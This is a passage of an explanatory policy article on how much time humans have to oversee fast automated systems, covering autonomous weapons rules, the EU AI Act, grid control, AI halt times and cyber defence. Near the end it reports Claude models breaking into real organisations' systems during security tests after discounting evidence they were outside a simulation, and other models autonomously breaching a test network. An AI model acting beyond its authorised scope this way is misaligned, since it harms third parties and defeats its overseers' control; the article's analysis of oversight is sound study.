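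If the official's version is accurate, a phone call to a supplier would have added to the time needed for approval. An intercontinental missile flies for roughly half an hour, so a call might be possible, though it would use up time that commanders need for other decisions. The 300-kilometre missile in the earlier example left people about 30 seconds, which is too little for a call. If Anthropic's version is accurate, the company had given its permission in advance and no call was necessary. Either way, a contract can settle the question of delay long before a launch, but it can't resolve Amodei's other concern, that an unreliable model might cause false actions.

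The June memorandum takes the Pentagon's side on who controls military AI. Agencies must make sure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or prevent its use. Nguyen and Horowitz observe in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the memorandum makes the military chain of command, rather than outside regulators, accountable for AI. This removes a possible outside check as well as a possible source of delay.

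### What the Red Cross proposes

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, published its position on autonomous weapons in 2021. It wants a binding ban on those whose effects people can't sufficiently predict and on those that target people. For the rest, it proposes four kinds of limit:

- **Targets:** only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles
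- **Time and place:** limits on how long a weapon operates, over what area and on what scale
- **Situation:** for example, use only where no civilians are present
- **Supervision:** people who can intervene and deactivate the weapon in time

A short-range gun on a warship on the open sea could meet these limits if its crew first checked for nearby aircraft. A Patriot battery near an air route would have much more difficulty, because an airliner may be within range of its interceptors, which reach 20 kilometres or more.

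The Red Cross and the Pentagon both accept that a weapon may fire without approval of each shot, and both want limits on time and place. But the Red Cross would restrict the situations in which any such weapon operates, while the American exemption depends mainly on the weapon's purpose. Restricting the situation seems more useful for preventing accidents like those of 2003, because the Patriot batteries had the right purpose but were operating among friendly aircraft.

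Neither approach sets a specific time for intervention. The Red Cross asks for "timely" intervention, a term as open to interpretation as the American "appropriate". A 2025 draft from the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and includes limits on targets, duration and area similar to those of the Red Cross.

More and more governments and campaign groups are calling for international regulation or a ban, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to begin drafting rules and gave experts two years to do it. The Science Diplomat reported that the governments left open whether the rules would be binding. The United States had wanted a five-year process leading to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

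### Could a person be "always involved" for five seconds?

The same month, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said afterwards they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke noted in December that China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

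Suppose a missile defence has five seconds from a confirmed track to the last useful moment to fire, and the gun needs two of them to aim. The agreement could mean at least three different things:

| Meaning of "involved" | What the person does | Is it possible here? |
|---|---|---|
| Approving the shot | Understands the threat and says yes within three seconds | Rarely, and with little judgement |
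| Supervising | Notices a mistake and stops the gun within three seconds | Rarely before the first shot, more often before later ones |
| Setting the conditions | Chooses the targets, sector and period beforehand | Yes |

Bessent's wording fits all three meanings. Under the first, both countries would have to give up the automatic modes of their close-range naval guns, or accept that those guns would often fire too late. Neither leader is likely to have meant this. Under the third, the agreement would change almost nothing, since people already set conditions for these weapons.

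It is also unclear which weapons make decisions "with AI". For decades, the Phalanx gun has compared the speed and course of objects with preset limits, without the machine learning that people now usually mean by "AI". An agreement that covered only newer software might exempt Phalanx but restrict a replacement that was better at recognising helicopters.

The two governments have been more precise before. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This commits them to approval mode for one kind of action. A useful agreement on conventional defences would probably need to be just as precise about which targets a machine may engage without approval, and where.

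Involving a person also does little good if that person only repeats the machine's conclusion. Horowitz, interviewed in Schneider's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, worries less about killer drones than about generals who trust their dashboards too much. That risk applies to slow decisions as well as fast ones, and allowing more time does not remove it.

### What European law asks of civilian AI

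The European Union's AI Act deals with a similar problem in civilian AI. It doesn't apply to AI that is only for military, defence or national security purposes. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, and ignore or reverse it. They must also have a stop button or similar control that halts the system in a safe state.

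For most high-risk systems, Article 14 doesn't require approval of each action. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a list of suspects. At least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, except in some police and border uses. Approval mode suits this case because a mistaken arrest is serious and taking a minute or two to check a face usually does little harm.

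High-risk systems include AI used as a safety component in supplying electricity, gas or water. An ordinary protection relay falls outside the Act because its definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules people have written. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the duties for these AI safety components were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

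A safe state is harder to find for some machines than for others. If software only recommends which power lines to switch, operators can carry on without it. If the software controls voltage, stopping it could remove equipment that is holding the voltage down, as the loss of power plants did in the 2025 Iberian blackout. A stop button for such a controller would need to switch the system to a simpler automatic control.

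Guidance for control rooms is more cautious than the law. In December 2025, American, Australian and other cybersecurity agencies published joint principles for using AI in the systems that run power grids and factories. They advise keeping people in charge of important decisions and providing failsafes so that a plant can carry on without the AI. Keeping people in charge is sensible for decisions that take minutes, such as which customers to cut off. When voltage gets out of control in 24 seconds, nobody could approve each adjustment, so keeping people in charge has to mean that they approve the settings and test them beforehand.

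### How long does it take to stop an AI system?

OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November 2026 account of its safety measures, that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Few developers have given any figure for this, and outsiders can ask for OpenAI's to be tested.

The 35 seconds start when somebody gives the order, so they correspond to action time. Noticing a problem and deciding to stop the job come first, and if those steps took two minutes, the whole response would take more than two and a half. Whether this is fast enough depends on what the model is doing. A model writing a long report could do little damage in that time. Knight Capital's faulty trading software built up unwanted positions in 2012 at an average of about $2.5 million a second, and at that rate 35 seconds would add roughly $86 million. A job faster than report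 writing would need automatic limits on each action as well as a halt order.

### Does cyber defence have time to ask?

Security companies argue that defenders must let software act without approval because attackers now use software too. CrowdStrike, which sells such defences, reported in its 2026 *Global Threat Report* that criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first computer they entered to another, and that the fastest took 27 seconds.

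These two figures support different policies. An organisation with staff on duty day and night can review an alarm and approve a response within the average of 29 minutes, but hardly within the 27 seconds of the fastest case. The company benefits if customers worry about the fastest case. Still, the average is a poor basis for a time budget, as it was for drivers. If even one intrusion in ten is too fast for approval, a determined attacker will try to be that fast.

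More capable AI is likely to speed up attacks further. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken through its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. This is strong evidence that software can carry out a whole attack, but weaker evidence that defenders who wait for human approval would respond too late, because the models' safeguards were off, a setup error gave them extra access, and nobody was defending the network.

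The strongest objection concerns false alarms. Suppose a company has 10,000 computers and its software wrongly isolates each of them once a year on average. That makes about 27 wrong isolations a day, and if each takes half an hour to investigate and reverse, staff spend nearly 14 hours a day on them. Isolating an office laptop is mostly an annoyance, but isolating a hospital's records or a grid operator's alarm system could be as harmful as the attack. An intruder who knows the rules could also imitate an attack to trigger isolation.

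AI agents can also misunderstand where they are. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, and discounted evidence that they were not. These models were attacking, but a defensive agent that acted against the wrong network could do the same kind of harm within seconds.

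Software and people could reasonably divide the work as they do on stock exchanges. Software can isolate a single laptop for a few minutes, and a person then decides whether to keep it isolated. For a shared database or a control room, owners would need to work out beforehand how much harm an interruption would do. The main rules discussed here leave this to the owners. Directive 3000.09 excludes cyber capabilities, and the AI Act doesn't treat components used solely for cybersecurity as safety components of critical infrastructure.

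### Who decides that there is no time?

All these exemptions and automatic modes rest on the claim that a person would be too slow. Critics object that the people who make this claim often want the automation. A manufacturer can sell a faster system, and a commander may prefer one that needs fewer crew. The usual reply is that anyone with the data can measure a deadline, because it is a physical quantity.

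The reply is only partly right, as the earlier example of the sea-skimming missile shows. A person has about 18 seconds to decide if the ship has to hit the missile eight miles away, and about 44 seconds if four miles is acceptable. The missile's speed and the radar's range are facts, but somebody chose the distance. There are good reasons to choose eight miles, such as having 42 seconds instead of 21 for another attempt if the first interceptor misses, but another engineer could dispute those reasons.

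The choice of threat has an even larger effect. The same ship had less than one second against the much faster Moskit missile. A designer who considered only the Moskit could justify automatic fire at everything, including slower objects that might be aircraft. An auditor should therefore ask for a separate deadline for each kind of threat, and for evidence that the system can tell the threats apart.

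Some deadlines result from earlier decisions, such as where to place a radar. CSIS argues that the whole chain of software from finding a target to striking it should count as a weapon system. An audit of that whole chain could show that slow processing at an earlier step had left the operator too little time, while a check of the final step would show only that the operator had been too slow.

Nuclear regulation shows that such audits can work. Plants calculate their own deadlines and time their own crews, but they must show the results to a regulator who can reject them. Military audits are harder because an enemy's new missile can suddenly change the deadline. The 2023 directive partly addresses this by requiring a new review of approved weapons if the expected countermeasures change substantially.

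Outsiders can see little of how the Pentagon applies its rules. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) cites a spokesperson's reported statement in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. It also criticises a provision that lets the deputy defence secretary waive the review when the military need is urgent. After the 2023 update, the department wouldn't tell reporters which weapons, if any, had been through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). It is harder to see how an attacker could use the number of exempted weapons than radar ranges or reaction times, which are understandably kept secret.

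Auditors with access to secret information can check more. In October 2026, a congressional watchdog reported that Pentagon AI projects, including some weapons, don't always closely follow the department's own guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The report covered AI guidelines in general, not deadlines, but inspectors with the same access could compare claimed response times with measured ones.

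They would need records to do this. Investigators had them for Vincennes but not for the Patriot battalion that shot down Nathan White. Directive 3000.09 provides for collecting data after a weapon enters service, as instructed by the Pentagon's testing office. It doesn't specifically require a record of how long the operator had to decide or how much of that time they used.
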